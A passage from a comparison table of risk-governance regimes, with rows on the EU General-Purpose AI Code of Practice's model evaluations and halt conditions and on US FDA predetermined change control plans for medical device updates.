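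| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, EU | Signatories; Commitment 4 concerns models with systemic risk | Model evaluations against measurable tiers, with a safety margin | The developer; the AI Office can question it | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable | Voluntary code for meeting binding duties that began in August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Predetermined change control plans, US | Medical device makers that choose to use one | Tests of each planned update | The company, with FDA approval | Record the failure and don't release the update | Guidance isn't binding, but an approved plan is; in law since December 2022 |
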